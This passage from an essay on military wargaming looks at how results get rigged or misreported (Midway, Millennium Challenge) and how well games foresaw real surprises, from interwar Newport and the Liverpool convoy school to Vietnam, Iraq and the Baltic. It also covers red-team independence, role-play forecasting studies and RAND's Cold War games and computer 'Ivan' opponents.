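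The evidence for this is thin. No records of the game survive, and the only participant who described the ruling was Fuchida Mitsuo, who commanded the *Akagi*'s air group. He published his account in 1951, in a book for Japanese readers who had become critical of their wartime leaders. Scholars have since found other errors in his claims. He wrote that Japanese aircraft were on deck and minutes from launching when the American dive bombers arrived, but according to official records, the Japanese planes were in their hangars. He also falsely claimed to have been at the Japanese surrender aboard USS *Missouri*.

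Even if Fuchida was right about the dice, Ugaki had a good reason to overrule them. In the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers from high altitude, much as in the game, and every bomb missed, so the three hits Ugaki allowed were, if anything, too many. Dive bombers from American carriers did the damage.

But the ruling also dismissed the question of how the carriers would handle an air attack. The dice exaggerated what high-altitude bombers could do, but the American player had still found the carriers and attacked them, and a real enemy might do the same with better weapons. Ugaki could have reduced the hits to none and still asked the carrier commanders how they would cope if dive bombers came next. According to the museum, he also refused to believe that the Americans would be so aggressive. A game with an opposing player is supposed to test such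 assumptions about the enemy's intentions.

Ugaki left the *Kaga* sunk, so even his reduced result showed that Japan could lose a carrier at Midway. The organisers then put the ship back for a later game about operations against New Caledonia and Fiji. They may simply have needed a full fleet to rehearse with, as Joint Forces Command did sixty years later, but they were now planning their next campaign as though they would lose no carriers at Midway. Hanson writes that officials twice rejected inconvenient outcomes and so prevented any meaningful analysis. This is fair if Fuchida's story is true, but there is no record to check it against.

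### Sponsors who already have an answer

None of this requires dishonesty. *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) describes three groups with enough power to spoil a game: the director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor. Some of them only mean to help. Downes-Martin, a professor at the Naval War College, once watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game during play because the director lacked the skill or the nerve to stop him. In another game, a senior leader and the sponsor's representative forced a change over the director's objections. The analysts then could not relate events after the change to those before it.

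A sponsor who wants a game to support an answer he already has is a more serious problem. Downes-Martin regards any attempt by such a sponsor to influence the design as a conflict of interest. He borrows a list of three conditions present in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the researchers thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. He warns that all three may apply to people with a stake in any game about an important national-security issue.

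Joint Forces Command came close to meeting all three. Kernan said he began with a high degree of confidence in the concepts, after 39 smaller trials and other preparatory events. The command had staked a great deal of money and prestige on the event, and nobody was going to repeat it. The same is true of many honest games, so this doesn't show that anyone cheated, but it is a good reason to give the umpiring and analysis to people with nothing to gain. Anderson and Dilegge say that the staff who had developed the concepts instead oversaw control, Red and Blue, and that concept writers also ran the analysis.

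The earlier, smaller trials had given the command a chance to find problems before the main event. One of them, Unified Vision, assessed in May 2001 how much a standing headquarters would add to a rapid decisive operation. Myers, an analyst at the command, writes that its findings helped make the concept mature enough for the main event. Anderson and Dilegge are more critical of the smaller trials as a group. They write that independent analysts found such serious problems that they recommended scrapping the concepts, and that the command got rid of the analysts and had its own staff produce more favorable answers. They add that the command ignored the results of a dry run for Millennium Challenge in which Van Riper had led an adaptive Red. If true, this means the command should have been prepared for how he played in the main event.

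Downes-Martin recommends that the sponsor not control the game's funding and that the director have no career stake in the outcome. Before designing the game, the director should ask the sponsor in person what he wants, why he wants it, why he doesn't already have it and when he is due to leave his post. When one sponsor's staff told Downes-Martin their boss's highest priority, he insisted on meeting the boss, who flatly contradicted them. If a superior orders a change during play, the director should warn him of the likely damage, carry out the order, and record the source and effects of the change in the game report.

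### Five places where a result can be fixed

*Wargame Pathologies* (2004), from the research organisation CNA, divides a wargame into ten parts, from its objectives to its audiences. Anyone who suspects a result was fixed can start by checking capabilities, permitted moves, adjudication, the opponent's freedom and reporting, all of which also exist in AI-run simulations.

Designers can rig a game by setting each side's capabilities before play starts, so the players never see anyone reverse a result. In Millennium Challenge, Red had to justify every weapon in detail and received only what such a country could plausibly own in 2007. Blue's weapons included an airborne laser and a naval interceptor that could shoot down ballistic missiles. The navy expected its first 50 of those interceptors in 2008, and Blue fired 67 more than it would have had even if they had arrived a year early. Van Riper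 warned against drawing any conclusion from Blue's success at missile defence. He thought the simulation was too crude to show whether most of Blue's other advantages mattered.

A ban on particular moves can settle a question without anyone intending it to. Red asked to have terrorists shoot down a chartered airliner on 27 July and a tanker aircraft the next day, to disrupt Blue's deployment. Control refused the airliner attack because the computer processing the deployment schedule was short of memory and could not stop to recalculate. Blue's forces arrived on time partly because of that refusal, so the event could no longer test the deployment plan.

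Adjudication can have the same effect even when Red is allowed to move. Most of Red's terrorist attacks made no measurable difference to Blue because control never worked out their consequences. Control's staff also used a computer model to estimate what would happen when Blue bombed Red's communications. They believed Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. Van Riper had planned for this and was using couriers, but the staff needed detailed briefings to understand that. An umpire with no wish to help Blue could have made the same mistake by assuming that the enemy would communicate as Americans do.

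Making the opponent's decisions for him restricts him more than banning some of his moves. A player who may not use mines or sarin can still try something else, which control may not have thought of. Once control makes Red's decisions, Red can no longer surprise control. Blue spent the first days of August hunting for Red's general, whose position Red's staff had entered in the simulation, but Blue's sensors could not find him. From 5 August control scripted his location each day, and on 9 August Blue's special forces killed him on schedule. The raid therefore did not test Blue's ability to find a hidden commander, and it could not have done so even with a fair umpire, an accurate weapons table and an independent red team, if control could still overrule that team.

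Whether a wargame is scripted or fair, its value depends heavily on honest reporting. At a review on 1 August, Blue's commander presented a planned special-forces operation as a sign that the operational net assessment worked. According to Van Riper, the information behind the plan had come from control's own special-forces staff, and control later worked backwards to connect it to the assessment's database. A reader of the official account could not have known this. Nate Jones compared the command's 752-page final report with Van Riper's and found that the command had described the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful".

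The Defense Science Board, an outside body, complained that the command's briefings did not separate what had happened from what people thought about it, and that the Board could not tell how far Red had been allowed to contest Blue's arrival. It advised the command to report, in order, what happened in the fight, what Red and Blue had each tried to do, what the command thought it had learned, and what it planned to do next.

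## How well did wargames anticipate real surprises?

Players in a fair, honestly reported wargame can still be wrong about the next war. Comparing games with later events gives four kinds of outcome: the players foresaw what happened and somebody used the warning, they foresaw it and nobody used the warning, no player imagined what happened, or the players expected something that never came. The games that the US Naval War College ran between the world wars are the most famous success, but they also included misses.

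### Newport and the Pacific war

Admiral Chester Nimitz commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War. In a lecture at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, which a Hoover Institution essay dates to 1960, he said officers had played out the war with Japan there so often, and in so many ways, that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise". *The Art of War(games)* (Breeze, 2025) quotes a longer version in which Nimitz made one exception, the kamikaze pilots who deliberately crashed into American ships late in the war.

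Records survive for 136 strategic games from those years, and in 127 of them the American fleet crossed the Pacific to fight Japan. The early plan was for the whole battle fleet to dash to the Philippines. Manila is 4,767 nautical miles from Honolulu, and the rules allowed Japanese submarines, destroyers and aircraft to attack along the way. In a 1923 game, the fleet arrived with 15 capital ships still in action. In 1928, ten battleships were afloat at the end. In a 1933 game, only seven were undamaged, and Japan's fresh battleships were waiting for the survivors. In discussions after the games, players said the dash could not be done.

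Each year's course ended with a month-long "Big Game". In another essay for the Hoover Institution, the naval historian Norman Friedman writes that an evaluator's comments on the 1933 game led the Chief of Naval Operations to revise the plan for a Pacific war into the one the navy carried out in 1943–45. By 1935 players were advancing through the Japanese-held islands and building a base at Truk, and by 1938 they had settled on a route from Eniwetok to Ponape to Truk. They had foreseen the kind of campaign but not its full route, since the real fleet took Eniwetok in 1944 and bypassed the other two.

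Historians disagree about how much the navy owed to the games. Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, argues that they made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution, and Lillard (2013), in *Playing War*, treats them as laboratories for experiments that were too expensive to run at sea. The Hoover Institution essay on Nimitz's lecture calls Nimitz's remark part of a myth and argues that the games mattered mainly for teaching a generation of officers, and much less for changing particular decisions. Murphy (2017), in *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, finds "a degree of hyperbole" in the remark. The 1933 revision is a fairly strong counterexample to the view that the games worked only through teaching, but it is one decision, and the navy soon stopped asking the College's opinion on matters such as the design of new warships.

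Besides the kamikaze, the players also missed the submarine campaign against Japan. Hoffman, in *America Adapting*, credits the navy's planners with anticipating Japan's opening moves and the general outline of its advance into South-East Asia. But he counts only five games in which submarines mattered, and in those they scouted for the battleships. About a quarter of the 1935 rules covered aircraft, and 3 per cent covered submarines. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan, which nobody had worked out in the games. The war plan had always ended with a blockade, so cutting off Japan's trade was a familiar idea, but the navy's submarine crews had neither the tactics nor the training to do it.

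The results were poor at first. Many captains were too cautious, and the navy relieved more than 30 per cent of them in 1942. Its torpedoes ran at least 11 feet deeper than their settings, and the Americans took nearly seven months to find out. Somebody had to fire a real torpedo into a net to reveal the fault. More games could not have exposed it, because a player who fires a torpedo in a wargame gets the result from a table, and whoever wrote the table assumed that torpedoes worked.

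Hoffman also describes how the players wrongly assumed that the war would reach its climax in a battle between lines of battleships in the western Pacific, because Alfred Thayer Mahan, the navy's favourite theorist, had taught that fleets decide wars that way. Aircraft carriers and submarines decided much of the war instead. Few of the players seem to have tested whether the expected battle would happen, although they had tested many routes to it.

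### The convoy school in Liverpool

The Western Approaches Tactical Unit has a similar reputation in Britain. The Royal Navy set it up in Liverpool in January 1942 to help escort ships protect Atlantic convoys from German submarines. Gilbert Roberts, whom the navy had discharged as medically unfit, ran it with a staff from the Women's Royal Naval Service. They taught through lectures and games played on a large floor. About 5,000 officers took the one-week course before the war ended.

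In the usual account, the staff also used the games to discover new tactics. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) describes U-boat captains who got inside a convoy, let it pass over them and slipped out at the back. The unit responded with a tactic called Raspberry, in which the escorts converged on the submarine. According to *A Game of Birds and Wolves*, a review in The Naval Review of a popular history of the unit, the escorts of convoy ONS.5 used the unit's tactics against 30 U-boats in a battle that commanders on both sides considered pivotal.

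In *Western Approaches Tactical Unit*, a talk at a wargamers' convention, Carlson (2025) accepts the unit's training record but disputes the inventions credited to it. He points out that the two books on the unit both rely on Roberts's unpublished memoirs, written more than 20 years later, when he was in poor health. Lloyd and colleagues cite both books, so their account is not independent support. Carlson compared the published instructions and concluded that Raspberry was a modified version of Buttercup, a manoeuvre by Frederic Walker, an experienced submarine hunter. He also found that German documents contradict Roberts's assumptions about how U-boats attacked.

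The unit's most famous game is doubtful too. Admiral Max Horton, who commanded the Western Approaches, is supposed to have played the submarine against Janet Okell, a young staff member, and lost five times in a row, but his biographer tells a different story. Carlson believes that Roberts, the adjudicator, skewed the results. If he did, Okell's wins are no evidence that the search pattern she used would have caught a real U-boat.

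The unit therefore counts as a success mainly for its training. It prepared thousands of inexperienced officers for attacks that were already happening, which was very useful but did not require foreseeing a surprise.

Other British analysts did look for attacks that the Germans had not yet made. During the war, operational researchers, scientists who used statistics to study military problems, argued for large convoys. If four convoys combine into one, the new convoy has four times the ships and area but only twice the perimeter. It also has four times the escorts, so they are twice as dense along the perimeter. A U-boat is therefore half as likely to get through, and one that does sinks about as many ships as before.

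This works only if U-boats attack by getting through the screen. Two wartime studies examined what would happen if they stayed outside it, under a single commander, and fired long-range torpedoes into the mass of ships. A large, dense convoy would then be an excellent target. Lloyd and colleagues built a computer simulation, calibrated it to two convoy battles from the winter of 1942–43, and found that the tactic would have sunk many more ships. The Germans never adopted it. They had no comparable research, Karl Dönitz ran the U-boat force in a very personal style, and Nazi propaganda celebrated individual captains who crept in close.

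The Germans did not attack in the way that was feared. Finding that attack was still useful, because it showed that the case for large convoys depended on how the enemy chose to fight. A method that is good at finding an opponent's best available move may be bad at predicting what he will actually do, since the two can be quite different.

### Warnings that changed nothing

In April 1914 the Russian army wargamed its plan to invade East Prussia, with Russian officers playing the Germans. In Breeze's account of the game, two Russian armies advanced well until they reached a region of lakes and rough ground, where they could no longer coordinate. The German team left a small force to hold up the northern army, moved everything else against the southern one and destroyed it. Four months later the real German army did the same at Tannenberg, and the Russians suffered more than 120,000 casualties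 while following what looked like the plan from the game.

Breeze lists this wargame among history's bad ones, which seems unfair to its players. The team playing Germany found the flaw, but the Russian army kept the plan. The army had a reason to keep it, since Russia had promised France an early attack on Germany and was still bound by that promise.

The American games on Vietnam are a more troubling case, because senior officials took part in them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ran Sigma I in April 1964 and Sigma II that September, when the participants included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force. In these games the United States put increasing military pressure on North Vietnam, including bombing, to make it stop supporting the insurgency in the South. North Vietnam kept supporting it, and the American side was drawn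 towards a larger war. Sustained bombing of the North began in March 1965. It did not end Hanoi's support for the insurgency, and by 1968 more than half a million American troops were in Vietnam.

The officials had some reason to doubt the game. Nobody could measure how much bombing Hanoi would endure, so its endurance in the game was a judgement by the Americans who played Hanoi and ran control. Someone who disagreed could reasonably call the result an opinion. William Jones, who designed and defended games of this kind at RAND, considered their findings only suggestive. But a suggestion that bombing will fail is a good reason to decide in advance what failure would look like and to check for it after a few months, which the officials could have done without believing the game.

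The warning from Desert Crossing seems to have been forgotten. In June 1999 US Central Command, then under General Anthony Zinni, brought together about 70 people from the military, the State Department, the White House and the intelligence agencies to discuss what might follow the fall of Saddam Hussein in Iraq. Even with the roughly 400,000 troops assumed in the planning, the participants expected rival groups to compete for power and neighbouring states to interfere. Their report warned that regime change would not guarantee stability.

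The United States invaded in 2003 with far fewer troops, and an insurgency and a civil war followed. Zinni, who had retired by then, later said that before the invasion he had suggested his old command look at Desert Crossing again, and the staff had never heard of it. If so, the planners didn't reject its warning, because they didn't know it existed. The National Security Archive obtained the report and published it only in 2006.

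### The Baltic games and Ukraine

In 2014 and 2015 RAND ran a series of games on a Russian invasion of Estonia and Latvia. David Shlapak and Michael Johnson reported the results in *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* (2016). Across many plays, with players who included military officers, Russian forces took at most 60 hours to reach the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga, the capitals. Shlapak and Johnson recommended stationing about seven brigades in the region, three of them with heavy armour.

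In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine and tried to take Kyiv quickly. Its columns stalled, ran short of supplies and took heavy losses, and by early April they had withdrawn from the north of the country. This failure does not necessarily mean that RAND had been wrong about the Russian army.

Comparing the war in Ukraine with the Baltic games is only partly fair. Ukraine is far larger than the Baltic states, and its army had been fighting in the Donbas for eight years. The defenders in the games were light forces with little depth behind them. Russia also attacked Ukraine along several widely separated routes, whereas the Baltic capitals are a short drive from the Russian border. Russia's failure to take Kyiv doesn't show that it would have failed to take Riga, and nobody has tested the 60-hour figure.

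The war does test an assumption that such games share, which is that a battalion ordered down a road will usually go. In Ukraine, many Russian units did not know they were going to war until just before it began, and some abandoned their vehicles when the fuel ran out. An umpire can reduce a unit's strength to allow for poor morale or supply, but only if they know about the problem, and outsiders had badly underestimated it.

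RAND ran the Baltic games to find out whether NATO's existing forces could stop a competent attack, and planners have good reason to assume that the enemy is competent. In *Gaming*, Brewer (1974) distinguishes such contingency planning from forecasting. He argues that a game can help people find a range of feasible outcomes and see which events matter most, but generally can't identify the single most likely outcome. On that reading, the games were a warning about NATO's defences, and they are a wrong forecast only if someone uses them to predict how a Russian army will perform.

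### Why famous cases give no success rate

Wargames were right in about half of these cases, but we can't infer from this how often they are right in general, because the cases aren't a random sample.

Many games are secret, and governments decide which records to release and when. Other records have disappeared, including those of Japan's game before Midway. Our knowledge of even the well-documented Newport games depends partly on luck. At a Hoover Institution panel, Friedman recalled finding files on them at the War College.

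Wargames that matched later events are also more likely to be remembered. Suppose twenty staffs game the same crisis and reach twenty different endings. If one of the endings comes true, that staff's report may become a standard example in military colleges, while the other nineteen go unread. Later readers then see one success in one attempt, although the staffs together did no better than twenty different guesses.

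Nimitz said that officers had played the war in many different ways, which makes his remark much weaker as evidence that the games predicted it. If enough people play enough versions of a war, one of them will probably resemble whatever happens. To score the games as forecasts, somebody would have had to write down before December 1941 which versions the College considered likely. Breeze is still right to see the variety as a strength, because players who have seen many possibilities are harder to surprise.

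The same applies to ignored warnings. Historians remember Desert Crossing because Iraq fell apart. If officials had ignored a warning from another game about a disaster that never came, hardly anyone would now tell the story. A list of ignored warnings that came true therefore can't show how often officials should have listened.

Murphy mentions that in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, analysts at the consulting firm Booz Allen repeatedly played *Gulf Strike*, a commercial board game, at the Pentagon's request to see what might happen next. Their predictions could have been scored properly against what did happen. A dated list of them, kept alongside similar lists for crises that subsided, would be better evidence than another famous anecdote.

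### Role-players against experts

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, came closer to a fair test. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002), he took six real past conflicts and disguised them so that participants would not recognise them. One was a pay dispute between nurses and their employers, and another involved artists who had occupied a museum to demand government support. Participants predicted what the parties had decided, and Green scored their answers against a short list of possible decisions.

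Green compared three forecasting methods. Some participants, mostly students, read a description of the dispute and used their judgement. Game theorists read the same material and could use whatever theory they liked. Other students received roles, met as the opposing parties and acted out the dispute until they reached a decision, which Green counted as the forecast.

| Method | People | Forecasts | Correct |
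|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 290 | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 21 | 99 | 37% |
| Role-play | 933 | 158 | 64% |

Experts in conflict predicted decisions only slightly better than chance when Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who studied forecasting at the University of Pennsylvania, tested them on eight conflicts in *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2007). Experts were right 32 per cent of the time and novices 29 per cent, while random guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time.

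Green and Armstrong's *Role Thinking* (2011) tested whether the role-players did better only because they had to consider the other side's point of view. Participants imagined themselves in each party's position without acting anything out. Across nine conflicts, accuracy was 33 per cent for novices and 31 per cent for experts. When separate people took the roles and dealt with each other, accuracy was 60 per cent.

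This result is the best quantitative support for Thomas Schelling's argument that two separate decision centres produce something that one analyst cannot. It also counts against Robert Levine's complaint about "ersatz people", because the students predicted the decisions much better than experts did, even though they were not nurses or hospital managers. For some conflicts, the structure of the situation may matter more than who is playing.

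This result has serious limits. The 158 role-plays in the first study covered only six conflicts, and a different six might have given a very different average. The groups were also unequal, since each role-play forecast took about six people while a game theorist usually worked alone. And most of the evidence comes from Green and Armstrong, who favour the method.

The list of possible decisions is the biggest limitation for anyone worried about a novel adversary. Green knew what had happened, and he wrote a description containing the considerations he thought relevant. The role-players had to find the right decision in the situation he had set out. They did not have to notice that an important party was missing or think of a move that wasn't on the list. In John Hanley's terms, the studies tested strategic indeterminacy but not structural indeterminacy.

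### Escalation in games and in real crises

Green's conflicts were mostly ordinary disputes, so they provide little evidence about games on nuclear crises. Those games have no comparable set of outcomes to score against. In *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, Averch and Lavin (1964) instead compared three RAND games with what they knew of real confrontations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The games were about imaginary European crises set in the later 1960s, and players could escalate as far as general war.

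In all three games, the Soviet team tended to answer each American move in kind. Averch and Lavin thought this was more common in the games than in history. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the Soviet Union could have answered American pressure with pressure on Berlin, but it did not. Averch and Lavin knew of no real crisis in which the Soviet Union had persisted as long as their Soviet teams did. They also suspected that real escalation would be much slower, but left open whether it would stop at a lower level, because both countries had such direct interests in Europe.

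They attribute this more to the design of the games than to the players' characters. All messages between the two sides went through control, so ambassadors could not talk privately with their counterparts, and neither side could send an unofficial agent whose promises it could later deny. A diplomatic note without a military move looked weak, so teams sent the two together. The other side then took the military move as a sign that its opponent was willing to go further.

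The American teams made this worse. They usually agreed to raise the pressure in small steps at first and to take large ones if that failed. After a few small steps, each met by an equal response, they concluded that more small steps would be useless and took a large one. Averch and Lavin thought the teams applied too little pressure early on and too much later.

In one game, the umpires, known as control, prolonged a crisis that might have ended. Control was playing a smaller country whose loyalty mattered to both sides. When the Soviet team heard that this country was wavering, it told control that it was ready to accept the American terms. Control then changed the country's behaviour so that the exercise could continue. The later escalation therefore resulted from control's decision and was not evidence of how Soviet leaders would act.

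Averch and Lavin gave no counts or scores, and their comparison is a judgement by two people who knew the games well. Similar moves appeared in all three games, but some of the same people played in all of them, which weakens the confirmation. Averch and Lavin wrote that crisis games predict poorly and are useful mainly for producing ideas to test by other means. Their paper is still valuable because they asked which features of the game had pushed the players towards violence. They also proposed a testable remedy, which was to let members of the two teams talk directly while control listened.

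### Which surprises do games catch?

In each successful warning, the players already knew the important facts, and playing or talking through the situation made them see how those facts would affect a plan. American officers knew how far away Manila was and how many ships a fleet might lose on the way. Russian officers knew about the lakes in East Prussia, and the participants in Desert Crossing knew about Iraq's divisions and its neighbours.

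Most of the surprises that the games missed involved ideas or facts that no player introduced. Nobody at Newport proposed that pilots would crash into ships on purpose, and nobody knew that the torpedoes ran too deep. Some of the missing knowledge was available elsewhere. German submarines had nearly starved Britain in 1917 by attacking merchant ships, yet the Newport players used submarines mainly as scouts. A player assigned to argue for a submarine war on trade might have corrected that. Correcting the torpedo tables would probably have required real-world tests.

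The players in the Russian game, the Sigma games and Desert Crossing gave warnings that were broadly right, but the people who received them ignored them. These are three cases out of a handful, all famous because the warning came true, so they can't show how often listeners are to blame. People can also misuse a game by trusting it too much. Between the wars, American submariners learned from navy exercises with real ships at sea that aircraft would easily spot them and that they should stay deep and hide. They wrote this into their doctrine and went to war with captains who were afraid to attack.

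## How independent must the opposing side be?

The officers who played Japan at Newport could not see the American side's orders, but they had taken the same courses, read the same Mahan, and thought about naval war in much the same way. That may be one reason neither side tried a submarine war on trade.

A red team, the people or systems assigned to act as the adversary, can be independent in at least four ways. Independence of information means that each side decides from what it could know in the situation, without seeing the other's plans. Independence of authority and career means that Red can make a damaging move, and report it, without permission from the people whose plan it is attacking and without risking its members' jobs. Independence of method means that Red works out its moves with different tools from Blue's, so it does not automatically repeat an error in Blue's calculations.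 Independence of mind means that Red's players have knowledge, habits and expectations that Blue's lack.

A red team can have one kind of independence without the others. In Millennium Challenge, Paul Van Riper had independence of information but lost his independence of authority when the exercise's controllers began directing his forces. A consultant from outside the armed forces has a different employer from the officers she is testing, but if she uses their combat model, its mistakes will affect her results.

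### Hunting missiles in J9901

*Red Teaming* (Sandoz 2001) describes J9901, the first joint experiment that the Institute for Defense Analyses conducted with US Joint Forces Command, in 1999 and 2000. Blue had to find and destroy mobile missile launchers, using sensors it might have by about 2015. Red had to keep its launchers intact and firing. Human players on both sides used the same computer simulation. Sandoz led the red team and wanted the Pentagon to use red teams more widely, so he had a stake in the experiment looking useful, but he is frank about what his team could not do.

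The two sides had only partly separate information. Before the first trial, Blue received a general description of Red's capabilities, but not the variations Red might try. Red received a general description of Blue's sensors and weapons, and the locations of the ports and airfields where Blue's forces would arrive. But the two sides had already met for two "Transparent War Games", in which one team talked through its intended moves while the other listened and noted improvements to its own plan, and then they swapped roles. Sandoz thinks this made both sides' ideas stronger, and it probably did. But it also makes the later trials weaker evidence of how Blue would handle an enemy whose thinking it had never heard.

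Red had much less independence in deciding what it could do. Its experts diagrammed everything that could make the hunt harder, such as decoys, concealment and more missiles, and the experiment's designers chose which of these to include. Red had to keep firing at a certain tempo and could not launch from towns or forests. It could not use its air defences aggressively, because that would have interfered with the study of how Blue managed its sensors. In some trials the designers also limited its use of hidden reloading sites.

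A launcher that has to fire regularly from open ground is much easier to find than one that can wait in a wood, so the share of launchers that Blue destroyed would be weak evidence about a real campaign. How the two sides adapted to each other is better evidence. As Blue improved, Red began to deceive it, fired missiles in salvos and prepared more of its operations in built-up areas, all of which made Blue's sensors perform worse. Blue changed its tactics in response.

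Red also devised countermeasures that it never got to play, such as disposable launchers, electronic decoys at remote sites and jamming of Blue's communications. Sandoz lists them as ideas for later experiments. He also lists the restrictions, so readers can work out which conclusions they affect. Joint Forces Command's critics wanted this kind of record from Millennium Challenge two years later.

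The sides' methods were not independent, because they shared a simulation that could handle only a limited number of ordinary vehicles on the roads. Real traffic might have hidden the launchers better, but neither side could discover that by playing. As for independence of mind, Red's experts included intelligence analysts, radar scientists from Lincoln Laboratory and people who tested missile tactics in the field. They knew a great deal about missiles, but most came from the same defence establishment as Blue. Sandoz recommends adding historians, social scientists, businesspeople and officers from allied countries. He also recommends running many trials with different teams, because players' decisions depend on their backgrounds.

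### Two Cold War games at RAND

The effect of players' backgrounds is surprisingly hard to measure, because people who think differently also tend to build different games. RAND had something like a natural experiment in the mid-1950s, when its mathematicians and its social scientists each designed a Cold War game. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, players used nuclear weapons in several rounds of the mathematicians' game but never in the social scientists' game.

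The mathematicians' game had fixed rules. Between them, the players ran 19 countries, which traded five commodities, formed alliances, sabotaged one another and fought conventional or atomic wars. Players could see one another's boards. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted experts to use their judgement in building the model but not in playing the game, and compared a player to an analogue computer. In one round, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, who ran an imaginary Middle East, then occupied both. The final round covered about two years and ended when atomic war broke out.

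The social scientists thought this was absurd and built a rival game, which they played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Specialists played the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and western Europe. They sent their moves secretly to referees, who could leak part of a move to the other side or pass on false information. A "Committee on Nature" added events that no government controlled, such as famines and the deaths of important people. In the last round, 13 team members, including three American diplomats, spent almost all their time on the game for a month. W. P. Davison of RAND wrote that players felt "a sense of crushing responsibility".

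*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference mainly to realism. On this view, the social scientists' game made players feel the weight of their decisions, while the mathematicians' game reduced a nuclear attack to percentages. The article concedes that nobody can be certain why the mathematicians' players used the bomb so readily, since they may have been testing the limits of the game or may not have taken it seriously.

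The rules suggest a less psychological explanation. A table in RAND's archive gives three levels of damage from a hydrogen-bomb attack. The first level applied if the attacker hadn't been hit earlier that year and the target hadn't been hit the year before. At that level, the target lost 50 per cent of its capital and 30 per cent of its population and armed forces. "Otherwise", it lost 30 per cent of its capital and 15 per cent of its population and forces. A third level did heavier damage in all cases. The archive has no explanation of how the levels fitted together, but if the first two lines mean what they appear to, a country that struck first would do about twice as much damage to its enemy's population as the enemy could do by striking back. A careful diplomat playing to win under those rules might also have struck first.

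The social scientists' rules favoured restraint. The Soviet and European teams had to act as they thought their governments really would, and no government had yet started a nuclear war against another nuclear power. The referees could reject a move as unreasonable in light of a country's past decisions. The players were also not independent of the designers, who had built the game to show that political judgement mattered. Two of the designers, Joseph Goldsen and Victor Hunt, played the United States in the last round, and a third, Hans Speier, was a referee.

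The two games therefore differed in their players, rules, secrecy and pace. To separate the effects, RAND could have had the mathematicians and social scientists swap games, but nobody seems to have tried this. If both groups had kept the peace in one game and dropped bombs in the other, the rules would have been the likely cause. If each group had behaved the same way in both games, the difference would probably have come from the players.

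Later games provide a partial check on whether the format encouraged restraint. RAND's social scientists helped the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) adopt their format, and political scientist Reid Pauly studied 26 games of this kind played from 1958 to 1972. The players were officials, officers and civilian strategists, and they used nuclear weapons in only two games. They showed restraint even though they were a very different group from the earlier players, which is evidence that the format mattered. But Pauly also found that elite players were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than other players, so the players mattered too. The rules probably explain much of the contrast at RAND, but the surviving evidence isn't enough to determine how much.

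### Several versions of the same enemy

In the 1980s RAND found a way to change how the opponent in a wargame made decisions without changing the rest of the game. The RAND Strategy Assessment System, which Paul Davis directed, could replace any human team with a computer model. A Red Agent modeled the decisions of the Soviet Union and its allies, a Blue Agent those of the United States and NATO, and a Green Agent those of other countries. A Force Agent calculated the results of combat.

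Davis and colleagues built alternative Soviet leaderships for the Red Agent, called "Ivans", rather than a single best estimate of the Soviet leadership. They also built alternative American leaderships, called "Sams". To make an Ivan, an analyst first wrote a short essay on that Ivan's view of the world, aims, values and temperament. The analyst then completed a checklist covering things like the Ivan's willingness to use nuclear weapons and his opinion of the Americans. Finally, the analyst sketched decision trees for a few important situations, such as what this Ivan would consider if he had already decided to invade Europe, and drew out some guiding principles.

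The programmers turned this portrait into many if-then rules. For example, one Ivan might have a rule that if NATO is mobilising, he should treat this as warning of a conventional war in Europe. During a game, the model assessed the situation, updated its assumptions about its opponent and chose a war plan. It could test the plan by simulating what would happen next, but the simulation used the model's own assumptions, which might be wrong. An Ivan who wrongly expected the Americans to back down could therefore choose a plan that looked excellent in his simulation but led to disaster in the game.

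The Ivans made up for a shortage of specialists to staff every Red team. The specialists also disagreed about how Soviet leaders would behave, and with several Ivans they did not have to agree. An analyst could run the same American plan against a cautious Ivan and a reckless one, with the same armies and rules of combat, and attribute any difference in the result to the change of Ivan. RAND's two Cold War games could not provide that comparison. Analysts with little programming experience could also read an Ivan's rules and find the one that had made it escalate.

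The gain was largest where the assumption was hidden in other models. In *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, Davis (1989) reports that when alternative Soviet strategies for attacking central Europe were tried, the choice of strategy proved critical to the analysis. Most combat simulations buried that choice in a script-like database, so a general who saw only the output might not have known that somebody had chosen the enemy's strategy.

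But adding more Ivans could not establish which one resembled the actual Soviet leadership. Davis and colleagues admit that they could not validate the models in the usual sense, because there had been very few superpower crises and no superpower wars. For the same reason, there were no real experts whose rules they could copy. They proposed to judge the models partly by whether the models did as well as human control teams and took into account the factors that experienced people thought important. Those standards are sensible for a research aid, but a model that meets them may share the experienced people's mistakes.

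Analysts usually made a new Ivan by changing rules within the same framework, so every Ivan went through roughly the same steps to reach a decision. The framework assumed a reasonably stable and rational leadership and left out the short-term, personal political pressures that can dominate ordinary crises. Comparing one Ivan with another would therefore not have revealed that a real Soviet leader might start a war to save himself from rivals in Moscow.

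The Ivans were also not a random sample of possible leaders. If an American plan worked against three Ivans and failed against a fourth, that would not make the chance of failure one in four, since an analyst could change the fraction by writing another cautious Ivan. The Pentagon would learn that the plan depends on the enemy not being like the fourth Ivan, and it would be worth asking an intelligence agency whether the enemy is.

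RAND has recently revived the idea with more modest aims. *The RAND Ontological Model for Assessing Nuclear Crisis Escalation Risk (ROMANCER)* (Geist, Goldfeld and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that simulates decision-makers in a nuclear crisis, with more attention to their thinking and emotions and less to military detail. Analysts can use it to test different assumptions and to notice strategies that are more likely to cause escalation than they look. It isn't designed to predict what particular leaders would do or to find good strategies. These aims seem about right, since analysts can vary the model's assumptions but can't check them against many real cases.

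### Copies and near-copies

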